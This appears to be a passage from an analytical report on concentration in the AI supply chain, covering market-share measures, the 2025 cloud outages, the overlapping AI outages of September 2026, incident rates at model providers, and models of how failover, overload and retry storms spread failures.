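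To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues kept only established relationships between companies and calculated each company's share of them. They report the HHI alongside the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all companies have equal shares and approaches 1 when one company has everything:

| Part of the map | Companies | Gini | Share held by top 10% | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 |
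| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 |
| Provision | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 |

By all three measures, chips and computing are the most concentrated part of the supply chain, and models come next. But the HHIs don't belong in the loss formula, because each edge represents a reported relationship regardless of its size. A small pilot project counts as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues merge repeated reports only within the same month, so a relationship with steady press coverage is counted once for every month it is reported. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, are linked in 48 separate months. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration.

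The HHIs also look so low because each relationship has two ends, and the shares cover customers as well as suppliers. In the earlier example of one provider with 99 customers, the provider is at one end of every link and so holds half of all the ends. This gives an HHI of about 0.25, although the provider is a monopolist and its loss would stop everyone. An HHI of 0.054 for chips and computing can therefore reflect much heavier dependence than it would in a normal market.

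Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as the number of companies grows. They cite the Gini coefficient, the top 10% share and 1/HHI, which all trend roughly upward to June 2026. However, a rise in 1/HHI means less concentration, because 1/HHI is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI.

All three trends could still be real, because they are trends in different measures. If five suppliers hold 20% each and 95 tiny ones enter and together win 10% of the market, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.85, because most suppliers are now tiny. But the HHI falls from 0.20 to 0.16, so 1/HHI rises from 5 to about 6, and an attacker who removes the largest supplier now removes 18% of the market instead of 20%. Losses in the model depend on the HHI and the largest share, not on the Gini coefficient. If the reported rise in 1/HHI is right, the map points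 to slightly smaller swings in losses over time.

Cen and colleagues also looked for chokepoints. They used an algorithm to sort the organisations into communities that deal mostly with one another, such as one around OpenAI and Microsoft and another around DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. They then counted each organisation's neighbours outside its own community. Google has the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI (496), Microsoft (459), Nvidia (443) and Anthropic (350). In chips and computing, Nvidia leads with 165 and AMD is second with 48, though the search began with Nvidia and not with AMD.

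From this they infer that the network is "sensitive to the failure of these actors". That is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it. About 55% of all edges run between communities, so the loss of one bridge leaves many others, and only a removal test would show how much the network depends on any of them. Bridges also matter less in a supply chain than in a communication network, because a customer is no better off if its failed supplier is in the same community.

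### Dependencies that outsiders can observe

Researchers can observe many of a website's dependencies directly instead of collecting them from press reports. Anyone who visits a site can find out which company provides its domain name system (DNS) service, which translates the site's name into an address. They can also see which content delivery network (CDN) stores copies of its pages close to users and which certificate authority vouches for its identity.

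*Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (Kumar, Asif and colleagues, 2021) examined how the 500 most popular sites in each of 50 countries, 15,774 different sites in all, depend on outside companies. The researchers connected through a machine in each country because sites often use different suppliers for visitors in different places. They counted a dependency as critical only if an outside company provided the service and its failure could make the site unavailable. For instance, a site that spread its DNS over two providers did not depend critically on either.

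The three largest providers served 91.2% of sites in the average country, and at least 56.2% in every country. Google alone served an average of 72%. But the share of sites that critically depended on an outside provider ranged from 9% for CDNs in China to 61% for DNS in China. The share of sites that would stop working if Google failed is therefore probably well below 72%. The gap between using a supplier and needing it is as large for websites as it is for AI.

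Kumar and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Kashaf and colleagues, who measured the world's 100,000 most popular sites from a single location in the United States. Of those sites, 84.8% depended critically on an outside DNS provider, and less popular sites relied on outside providers more. If AI services follow the same pattern, a map of large, well-known companies will understate how many customers have no second supplier. A company's model provider is also much harder to observe than a website's DNS provider, because a tool such as one used by a hospital contacts the model from its own servers, where users can't see the connection.

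Researchers can measure one part of the AI supply chain from outside in the same way. AI agents use remote servers to search databases, send messages or run code, and many reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic developed. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 remote MCP servers in June 2025. Of the 76 that responded, 65 were behind Cloudflare's network. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) by network was 0.736, almost three times the conventional threshold of 0.25 for a highly concentrated market.

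This number depends heavily on the sample. Sohail took all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that also hosts the servers it lists. Of the 76 that responded, 56 came from Smithery and share one Smithery domain, which suggests that they are all behind Cloudflare. If so, only 9 of the other 20 are behind Cloudflare, and the HHI for those 20 is about 0.28. That is still highly concentrated, but 20 servers are too few for a firm conclusion, and concentration may be quite different among private servers inside companies.

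The Smithery servers also show that counting networks can miss a supplier. Of the 56 servers, 53 asked for a login that Smithery appears to handle centrally. A fault in that login system could block access to tools from many developers even while Cloudflare was working normally.

Self-hosted models, which run on computers that the user controls, are spread much more widely. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the Internet daily for a year for servers running Ollama, a popular program for using downloaded models. They found 152,137 addresses in 4,465 networks, with an HHI of only 0.024. The ten largest hosting companies still accounted for 46.7% of the observations, so self-hosted models often run on a hosting company's machines. Anyone could reach these servers, usually because of careless configuration, and they may not be typical of better-protected ones.

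Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched an existing index of Internet-connected machines for 15 programs, including Ollama, and found 320,102 services in April 2025. Amazon hosted 88,257 of them, or 28%, compared with less than 2% in Xu and colleagues' data. The two studies cover different software, but they disagree even on Ollama alone. Hou and colleagues list 155,423 Ollama servers, while Xu and colleagues' daily scans found at most 16,821 that month, possibly because the index kept records of servers that had already gone. Depending on the study used, estimates of the share of self-hosted models that would stop if Amazon's cloud did could differ by more than a factor of ten.

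Servers spread across many networks can still fail from a common cause. All the servers in Xu and colleagues' study run Ollama, so one serious fault in that program could affect machines in thousands of otherwise unrelated networks.

### Shares of models, clouds and chips

The most recent estimates for commercial models come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, whose *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies. The firm estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to a report in a Chinese business newspaper (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*). A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Squaring and adding each year's shares gives an HHI of about 0.41, up from about 0.28. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, which it ranks first.

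Spending is only a rough guide to dependence. According to the same survey, models with downloadable weights handle 19% of the text that US companies process with AI but receive 4% of the money, because they cost about a fifth as much per unit of text. A hospital that depends entirely on a cheap model would affect the spending figures far less than a software company with a huge bill for experimental agents that it could do without for a week.

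A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat points to a different leader. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that 162 companies named the main platform they use to build and run AI agents. OpenAI's came first with 33%, followed by Google's with 24% and Anthropic's with 11%. The survey also separates use from reliance better than spending data does. Of the 45 companies that had Anthropic's platform, only 17 called it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that had OpenAI's.

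The sample is small, and a platform for building agents is a different product from the model behind it. Still, an attacker who wanted to stop as much AI work as possible by removing one company would choose Anthropic based on the spending figures and OpenAI based on the platform figures. To pick the most damaging target, an attacker would need to know how much work actually depends on each company, which neither survey measures and real attackers often won't know.

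The cloud market is less concentrated. Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, followed by Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each. A year earlier, Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The three leaders' combined share has hardly changed since 2023. It was 61% that year, 62% in 2024 and 63% in the third quarter of 2025, according to heise's *Cloud Market*, and is now back at 61%. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the model developer xAI, have entered the ten largest providers for the first time.

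These figures cover all kinds of computing, so the shares for AI alone may differ. They also treat each company as a single node, as the map by Cen and colleagues does. If Amazon's 26% were spread evenly over ten regions that failed independently, its contribution to the HHI would drop from 0.068 to 0.007. The market would then be much less concentrated for power cuts and fires than the company shares indicate, but the full 26% would still apply to a failure that reached every region.

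The available measures differ by more than a factor of thirty:

| What is counted | Date | Largest supplier | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tool servers, by network | June 2025 | Cloudflare, 86% | 0.74 | Sohail |
| Company spending on model APIs | September 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | 0.41 | 岳 |
| Main platform for AI agents | August 2026 | OpenAI, 33% | at least 0.18 | Marshall |
| Cloud infrastructure spending | Third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, 26% | 0.14 | Haranas |
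| Exposed Ollama servers, by network | 2025–26 | Alibaba, 8% | 0.02 | Xu and colleagues |

If each model provider were down 1% of the time and failures were independent, the share of spending affected would average 1%, with a standard deviation of 6.4% at an HHI of 0.41. At the cloud market's HHI of 0.14, the average would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 3.7%.

This model fits chips less well. The relationship counts by Cen and colleagues suggest that Nvidia is far ahead of other designers, but they don't measure sales. Even exact sales figures would cover only new deliveries. If a designer stopped supplying chips, those already installed would keep working, so almost no customers would be down at first. The designers' market shares also wouldn't show their common dependence on TSMC.

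An AI service needs several of these layers at once. If a request passes through five layers and each is independently down 1% of the time, the service is down 4.9% of the time, so the average accidental loss grows with the number of layers. An attacker needs to disable only one layer and can choose the one where a single supplier has the largest share. Competition in one layer, such as cloud hosting, doesn't protect customers who all depend on the same supplier in another, such as the model or the front end.

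Overlap between layers also affects losses. Cen and colleagues found reports of Google and Anthropic, two competing model providers, supplying one another in 34 separate months. If a model provider with 55% of the market ran entirely on one cloud, removing that cloud would stop at least 55% of model use, whatever the cloud's own market share. Most large model providers spread their work over several clouds, and how much of that work could continue after losing one cloud depends on contracts and spare capacity, which market shares don't measure.

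## What accidents at large providers have shown

Past accidents are better evidence of how often suppliers fail, and whether they fail together, than market shares are. Google, Amazon and Cloudflare each had a major accidental outage between June and November 2025, and each published an account of how it happened.

### Google, Amazon and Cloudflare in 2025

Google checks every request to its cloud services to make sure the customer has permission to make it and hasn't used up a quota. The program that does this, Service Control, runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a database there. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full report on how this check failed worldwide on 12 June.

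On 29 May, Google added a new type of quota check. It installed the code one region at a time, which normally exposes a fault before it can do much harm. But the new code ran only when a policy used it, and none did during the rollout, so the code reached every region without ever having run. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies policies to all its regions within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. Service Control couldn't handle the blanks, and it kept crashing and restarting in every region.

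Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one larger region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the whole incident as lasting 7 hours 27 minutes. Google's status page also went down, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

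The affected products included Agent Assist, Google's AI tool for contact-centre staff. Google's report doesn't name any customers, but Tech Architecture Stories' *What Caused Google Cloud's Massive June 2025 Outage* lists Claude, OpenAI and Cloudflare among the services hit.

Amazon's outage began on the night of 19 October in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need in order to work. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly writes a new list of the database's network addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. Each Enactor runs in a different availability zone, so that the others can carry on if one zone fails. That night they interfered with each other:

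1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the list in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The clean-up then deleted that old list, leaving the database with no addresses at all.
5. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

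The failure was possible only because the region had more than one copy of the Enactor, which protected it against the loss of a zone.

Engineers restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours, but the outage continued. Servers that were already running had stayed up, but the system that manages them had lost its registrations while the database was out of reach, and it failed under the load of renewing them all. AWS had no established procedure for that. An AI company could have kept going only if it already had enough servers running to meet the morning's demand. AWS puts the end of the disruption at 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, fourteen and a half hours after it began, and some customers' data-analysis clusters stayed down until the next day.

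Most of the damage stayed in Northern Virginia, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, but some customers elsewhere had trouble logging in. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, the data-analysis service, could not run queries with ordinary AWS credentials in any region, because it looked those credentials up in Virginia.

Perplexity, an AI search company, went down that night, and its chief executive blamed AWS. The outage also hit Amazon Connect, which companies use to run contact centres, and some callers heard busy tones or dead air. The bank's human contact centre is supposed to take over when its AI support agent fails, but if both run in the same region, one outage can take down both.

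The third outage, on 18 November, started with a change to database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a customer's website is a person or a bot. A file lists the traits the model considers, and Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes to respond quickly to new kinds of bot. After the permissions change, the query that builds the file began returning duplicates. The file, which normally listed about 60 traits, grew past the limit of 200, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed.

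Errors at Cloudflare began shortly after 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06. The company called the outage its worst since 2019. *Post-Mortem*, an article for software developers, lists ChatGPT among the services that became inaccessible.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad copies of the file alternated, and the company's status page, which ran entirely on other companies' systems, went down at the same time, which turned out to be a coincidence.

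Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every visitor to their websites received a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people. The same bad file caused an availability failure for some customers and an integrity failure for others.

All three companies had multiple copies of the part that failed. Google had one Service Control per region, Amazon had three Enactors, and Cloudflare had machines all over the world. Copies help when accidents hit them one at a time, but these faults spread through the software and data that the copies shared. The lower estimate of Amazon's contribution to the HHI treated its regions as independent suppliers, but a cloud company's regions are not independent in accidents like these.

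Power failures fit that assumption better. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an external power failure stopped work in one London zone on 20 October 2026. The incident lasted about six hours and disrupted several services in the region. Google Cloud also reports that in July a three-millisecond voltage drop led to three services in a Dutch zone being interrupted for 14 hours 55 minutes. That interruption lasted about twice as long as the June 2025 incident but affected one zone instead of the whole world. The theory of highly optimized tolerance would predict this difference, because providers designed zones with power cuts in mind.

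### The overlap of 3 September 2026

Each of the 2025 outages began at one company. On 3 September 2026, three competing AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, failed at overlapping times. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described outages as common but a simultaneous failure of all three as unusual.

The timeline below combines the companies' status updates with times from later news reports. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) recorded the status updates.

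| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok goes down |
| 13:41 | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause of Claude's errors |
| 14:43 | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix, but its status page later records more errors |
| 15:25 | All but two Claude models have recovered |
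| 16:16 | Claude's incident ends |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 17:00 | Grok recovers |

ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok all had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. Google never reported an outage of Gemini, although user complaints rose (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*).

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, gave the clearest explanation. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes the company's statement, which blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to "our impacted compute partners". The statement didn't name the partners or give the cause of the Memphis outage. Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue", and OpenAI cited a routing error. Neither mentioned an outside supplier when WIRED asked.

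Anthropic contracted for computing capacity in Memphis. It announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) places Colossus 1 in Memphis and dates the deal to May. SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a larger arrangement covering Colossus and Colossus II, with Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

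Anthropic was renting computers in Memphis from a rival model developer, so a fault there could have disrupted both Claude and Grok. Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from other suppliers, including Amazon and Google, so losing Memphis might have disabled only part of its service. That would fit the errors, which affected several models and cleared up sooner for some than for others. But the lease doesn't show where Claude was running that morning, and neither company has confirmed that the Memphis outage caused Claude's errors. Claude's recorded start is also seven minutes earlier than Grok's, though status pages aren't precise enough for the order to mean much.

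The case for including OpenAI is weaker, because its trouble started more than an hour later and it had its own explanation. Users leaving Claude and Grok may have added to its traffic, but OpenAI did not cite that as a cause. Some reports blamed a Microsoft region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no entry for it in Microsoft's official outage history. ITPro reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had announced no cloud downtime, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its own services were working normally. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) concluded that public information had not confirmed a common cause. Customers have little chance of working out for themselves whether outages share a cause unless providers disclose which sites they share.

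### How often model providers fail, and for how long

Most failures at model providers attract much less attention than these. OpenAI (2026) has published write-ups of several, and Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a longer one:

| Incident in 2026 | What set it off | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 4 March | A scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced model capacity | 30 minutes |
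| Anthropic, 26–27 March | A slow internal network disrupted the system that runs the models | 9 hours 47 minutes |
| OpenAI, 14 July | A routing change sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity | 40 minutes |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Cloud maintenance cut capacity for an internal service in one region | 57 minutes |
| OpenAI, 23 July | An infrastructure provider's network maintenance spread to devices it was not meant to touch | 6 hours 42 minutes |
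| OpenAI, 25 July | A configuration update didn't work with the version of an internal service in use | 51 minutes, then 34 more |

Five of the six incidents began with software, configuration or maintenance. The published summary of the sixth, Anthropic's, doesn't explain why the network was slow. Companies choose which incidents to write up, so these six aren't a fair sample, but an internal study at a large provider found a similar pattern. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents a classification of incidents based on a year of operations and tests it on 156 severe ones. About 60% of incidents were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs a model to produce its answers, and about 40% of those failures were timeouts. Monitoring automatically detected about 74% of incidents. About 28% needed an urgent code fix, and engineers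 ended many of the others by redirecting traffic or adding capacity.

On 23 July, a defence against attackers made an accidental outage at OpenAI worse. Three and a half hours in, services had begun to recover when the infrastructure provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic switched on across more regions. It dropped legitimate traffic and caused a second wave of errors. Cloudflare's outage started in a system for keeping out unwanted visitors. Defences like these lower the risk from attacks, but they add components that can fail, and often every request has to pass through them.

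The number of outages at each provider depends heavily on who is counting. Ookla, a network measurement company, used complaints from US users on the website Downdetector and counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four major AI services had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

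Those figures exaggerate the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and then grew quickly, so its median was low and easy to exceed tenfold. ChatGPT's median was higher, but it had the largest single spike, with about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. On 3 September, when both services failed, ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports in the United States at its peak and Claude roughly 1,400, but these counts reflect how many people use each service as well as how badly it failed.

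The providers' own incident records show a smaller gap. For January 2026, IsDown, which monitors status pages, counted 24 incidents at Anthropic, totalling 88.8 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, totalling 44.8 hours. It found none at xAI, DeepSeek or Google's Gemini. It would be remarkable if all three had gone a full month without a fault, so they may well have a higher threshold for announcing one. A typical incident at Anthropic or OpenAI took 30 to 60 minutes to resolve, but a few long ones raised the averages to about 3.7 and 3.2 hours.

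OpenAI's public history lists 36 incidents for July 2026 and 19 for August. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of record to study eight services from three providers. It found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover, and that OpenAI was better at stopping a fault in one service from affecting its others. At both companies, failures followed strong weekly and monthly patterns. If two providers both tend to fail when demand is high, their failures will coincide more often than by chance, even if they share no supplier.

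Availability, the percentage of time a service works, reflects both how often outages happen and how long they last. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts Claude's API at around 99.05% for the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute considers this substandard for business use. Notebookcheck reported that the 90-day figure had risen to 99.5% by early September. OpenAI reported 99.64% for ChatGPT, 99.94% for its APIs and 100% for Codex.

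OpenAI's uptime percentages can understate the downtime an individual customer experiences. Its incident of 23 July affected the APIs and Codex for up to 6 hours 42 minutes, but 99.94% uptime over 90 days allows only about 1 hour 20 minutes of downtime. The incident affected only some users, so the calculation presumably gives partial failures less weight. A hospital whose requests all failed during the incident would have had much lower uptime that quarter than the published figure.

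Availability also leaves out integrity failures. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and several universities, examined four years of incidents at a large provider in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They included problems with the quality of generated content.

These figures allow a rough check on the idea that concentration is harmless on average if the largest supplier is also the most reliable. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of US companies' spending on model APIs and OpenAI 31%. If their APIs are down 0.5% and 0.06% of the time, respectively, the average combined loss is about 0.29% of spending. If their shares were swapped, it would be about 0.19%. Concentration therefore made accidental losses somewhat larger in this period, because the provider that received the most spending had the lower availability.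 Still, both providers were down less than 1% of the time, and Claude's availability improved between April and September.

The counts also help to judge whether the outages on 3 September coincided by chance. At the August rate, an OpenAI incident had about a 9% chance of starting during Grok's three and a half hours of downtime, although many of the August incidents were probably smaller. An overlap by chance would therefore not be surprising. But at the January rate, an Anthropic incident had less than a 1% chance of starting within seven minutes before or after Grok's. This favours a common cause for Claude and Grok but not for ChatGPT. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because people are more likely to notice the days when outages coincide.

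Overlaps between partial failures should be fairly common. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents in January were independent, and none overlapped within the same company, both companies would have had an open incident at the same time for about five hours that month. Under the same assumption of independence, the September availability figures for claude.ai and ChatGPT imply that both would be fully down together for only about three minutes in 90 days. Customers who keep a second provider in reserve therefore need to know how often both are too impaired to use, and the published records don't show that.

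### Robustness that depends on recovery

The record for AI suppliers looks different from the networks of 2000, where random failures rarely hit a hub. Google, Amazon and Cloudflare all had major accidents within six months, and one blank policy reached every Google region in seconds. It isn't clear whether hubs fail more or less often than other nodes, because small companies' outages rarely make the news and few small companies publish post-mortems. But hubs do fail, and an accident at one can be about as widespread as an attack on it. The claim that each accident stops only a few services therefore does not hold.

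Large providers are fairly robust to accidents when losses are averaged over time, because their services come back. Amazon's outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, or 0.17% of a year, so a customer that was down for all of it and had no other trouble that year would still have had 99.8% availability. Most incidents at model providers end much sooner. But a bank that cannot screen payments for half a day has a serious problem, and a record of only a few years may not yet include the worst accident.

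Recovery was quick largely because the accidents destroyed very little. Google could switch off the faulty code, and Cloudflare could restore an old file. Operators can't undo physical destruction that way, as the strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed. It also helped that no attacker was trying to bring the faults back. Once engineers understood the fault, most of the remaining delay came from congestion as systems restarted.

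An attack on a hub may therefore spread little further than an accident would, but last considerably longer. The attacker could choose damage that is slow to repair, or wait until engineers have fixed it and strike again. OpenAI's own deployment system accidentally did something similar on 25 July, when it reinstalled the faulty update about an hour and a half after engineers had removed it.

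## How one failure spreads through failover, overload and mutual dependence

When a provider fails, its users' software resends the same requests, and some users switch to a rival. Both reactions can put extra load on systems that are still working, and those systems may fail too if they have too little spare capacity. The earlier loss calculations left this out, because in them a supplier's customers had no effect on any other supplier.

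### Overload in networks

In 2002, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, added traffic to the kind of network that Albert and colleagues had studied. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load $L_j$ is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

$$C_j = (1+\alpha)L_j.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the spare capacity as a fraction of normal load. When a node disappears, the paths that used it shift to other nodes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity then fails too, and this repeats until no remaining node is overloaded.

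Motter and Lai simulated this on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which the number of links per node followed a power law. Removing one random node did almost no harm on average. When every node had 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, the largest connected cluster shrank by more than 20%. In a network where every node had exactly three links, no single removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. A network with about as many links, but spread unevenly across its nodes, shrank to less than a tenth of its size under the same conditions.

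This result is much closer to the claim about AI than the simulations of 2000 were, because one well-chosen target is enough to cause a large cascade. Maps of two real networks gave similar results. On a map of 6,474 Internet operators, removing one important operator could disconnect more than 20% of the others at spare capacities up to 40%, while random removals rarely started a cascade once spare capacity was above 5%. In the power grid of the western United States, nodes have fairly even numbers of links but very uneven loads. Removing one heavily loaded node more than halved the grid's largest cluster, even with 100% spare capacity. Removing one of the best-connected nodes did not cause a large cascade, so an attacker would have had to choose a target by its load rather than its number of links.

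An overloaded node vanishes in this model, whereas a real service often just slows down. In *A model for cascading failures in complex networks*, Crucitti, Latora and Marchiori let overloaded nodes keep working at reduced speed, so that traffic gradually avoids them. They tested networks of 2,000 nodes and 10,000 links. With less than about 10% spare capacity, the unequal network collapsed even when a random node was removed. It needed about 30% to survive the loss of its most loaded node. The corresponding figures for the homogeneous network were 2% and 6%. The unequal network is therefore robust to accidents but fragile to a single targeted attack only when its spare capacity is between about 10% and 30%.

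These percentages don't carry over to real systems. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, stress that such models show possible mechanisms but can't make precise predictions for a particular system. Small changes in a model's rules can also change its results. Power-grid models that remove overloaded lines one at a time produce blackouts of a wide range of sizes, while similar models that remove all overloaded lines at once produce mostly small or very large blackouts.

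### How much spare capacity model providers would need

Users of AI services don't follow shortest paths, but the same reasoning applies when they switch providers. Suppose a provider with a share $s$ of the market fails, and a fraction $f$ of its users switch to the surviving providers in proportion to the survivors' own shares. A survivor with share $s_i$ then receives extra load of $f s\,s_i/(1-s)$. Dividing by its normal load $s_i$ gives the spare capacity it needs:

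$$\alpha \ge \frac{f s}{1-s}.$$

If a provider with half the market fails and all its users switch to the surviving providers in proportion to their market shares, each survivor needs spare capacity equal to 100% of its current load. If the failed provider had 20% of the market, each survivor needs 25%. If only half the users switch, these figures fall to 50% and 12.5%. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic has 55% of API spending. If spending were a good measure of load, each survivor would need 122% if Anthropic failed and all its users switched. Users may also crowd onto one rival. If everyone leaving a provider with half the market chose the same rival with a 20% share, that rival would need 250%.

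Beyond the limit, the outcome depends on how an overloaded provider reacts. It may fail completely, as in Motter and Lai's model, or turn away the requests it can't handle and serve the rest. The table shows both cases for the earlier market with shares of 50, 30 and 20%, assuming all the failed provider's customers try to switch. The average treats each provider as equally likely to fail, and the worst case is the failure of the largest.

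| Spare capacity | Average loss if overloaded providers fail | Worst loss | Average loss if they turn away the excess | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 27% | 45% |
| 30% | 67% | 100% | 15% | 35% |
| 50% | 33% | 100% | 8% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If nobody switched providers, the average loss would be 33% and the worst loss 50%. With 30% spare capacity, failover doubles the average loss if overloaded providers fail, but more than halves it if they turn away the excess. With 50% spare capacity, the market absorbs the failure of either smaller provider without loss, but the whole market goes down if the largest fails.

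Providers limit how many requests they accept, which makes a complete cascade much less likely than in the model. But Trout and colleagues point out that rate limits, smaller substitute models and other failover arrangements mainly manage load for individual organisations, and nobody coordinates where all the displaced users go.

### Why spare capacity is low

Keeping a chip idle in case a rival fails costs almost as much as using it. Slack, the workplace messaging company, described this problem in a May 2026 account of its AI features. When it ran models on rented servers, the Nvidia chips it wanted were often unavailable, and new servers started too slowly to handle sudden demand. It later reserved a fixed amount of processing capacity from Amazon, but it had to reserve enough for the American morning peak, so it paid for much of that capacity to sit unused at night and at weekends.

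For some Slack features, peak demand was ten times demand in the quietest hours. Slack moved its less urgent work to capacity that Amazon shares among many customers, and sent requests there when its own reserve ran out. Sharing saves money because customers rarely all need extra capacity at once. But when a large provider fails, they may well all need it together, and the same spare chips can't be a full reserve for each of them.

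The effect of a failure also depends on the time of day. A provider with spare capacity equal to 20% of demand at its peak has 140% when demand halves. The market could therefore absorb a failure at night that would overload it in the morning. An attacker can choose to strike at the peak, whereas accidents can happen at any hour, although some cluster at busy times.

Intercom, which sells a customer-support agent called Fin, says it has enough reserve capacity to handle two to three times Fin's normal traffic. Bhatt (2025), in *Fin*, credits the company's relationships with its suppliers and says that such a buffer "is not easy to come by". A hospital with a small contract might find one harder to get. It is also unclear how much of Intercom's buffer would remain if its suppliers faced extra demand from everyone else.

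### Retry storms

Repeated requests can overload a provider even if nobody switches providers. Many programs automatically try again when a request fails or takes too long. This helps with a brief fault, but during an overload it adds requests that the provider can't handle.

Suppose a provider receives 20% more requests than it can answer, and each user's software tries a request up to three times. If the provider keeps answering at full capacity, it can serve five-sixths of the requests, and the rest fail all three times. Each attempt then fails about 55% of the time, and total attempts rise to 2.2 times capacity. Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If the application, the gateway and the library that contacts the provider each make up to three attempts, one question from a doctor can become 27 requests.

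A retry storm can outlast its cause. If a provider normally runs at 90% of capacity and a fault makes every request time out, sending each request three times raises attempts to 2.7 times capacity. Attempts can stay at that level after engineers fix the fault, because the overload now causes the timeouts. The chips may also spend time on answers that the users' software has stopped waiting for.

In October 1986, as Crucitti and colleagues recount, the Internet connection between two sites in Berkeley only 200 metres apart slowed by a factor of 100. Computers were resending data that was merely delayed, which made the delays worse. During Google's outage in June 2025, copies of Service Control similarly overloaded the database they all read from as they restarted.

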